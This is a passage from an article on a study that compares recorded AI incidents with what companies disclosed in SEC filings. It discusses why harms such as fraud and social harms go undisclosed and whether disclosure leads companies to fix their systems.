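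Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to differences in who can make the company pay. A faulty driver-assistance system can lead to lawsuits, recalls and lost sales. When a search engine weakens a country's independent press, the harm is spread across the public and few individuals have a legal claim. Discrimination and privacy loss fall in between, since victims can sometimes sue or complain to a regulator. Filings covered fewer than half of those incidents.

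Fraud is the most important case for a harm-weighted ranking, because it comes at or near the top of most incident counts. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents. In a typical case, criminals run deepfake advertisements on a social network. The victims lose money, and the law largely protects the platform from liability for what others post. Even if a platform's managers accept that fraud does more recorded harm than any other failure, they may still have a stronger financial reason to fix something else.

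This seriously weakens the claim that people will act on a short ranked list. A company can learn from a list what does the most harm, but the list does not make that harm expensive for the company. The researchers argue that public authorities could make it expensive through fines. The EU AI Act, for instance, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

The filings are only indirect evidence of what companies care about. Securities law requires companies to disclose the risks investors face, so a lawyer may correctly leave out a harm that the company's engineers are working hard to prevent. One incident may also be too small to affect a company as large as Amazon, which had disclosed the relevant risk type in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents.

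The sample also leaves out some of the most important developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. For the companies it covers, the study probably overstates disclosure, because it often counted a general warning about AI errors as a match.

The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of many risk types rose together after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that companies were responding to general attention to AI more than to their own incidents. Social harms were the exception, with 96% undisclosed since 2024.

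### Disclosure and repair

A company can disclose a risk without reducing it. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and their warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. A standard paragraph about AI errors could likewise protect a company from lawsuits even if its chatbot keeps making those errors.

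Companies also repair systems without revising their filings, so the 1% figure doesn't measure how often they make repairs. Allmendinger and colleagues give several examples of changes after incidents, which they attribute to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot.

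Some kinds of disclosure seem to lead companies to fix problems. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Both disclosures showed how particular companies had performed, which a general warning or a ranking of failure types does not. The publisher of an AI ranking might therefore get a stronger response by also listing each company's incidents under each failure type, adjusted for exposure.
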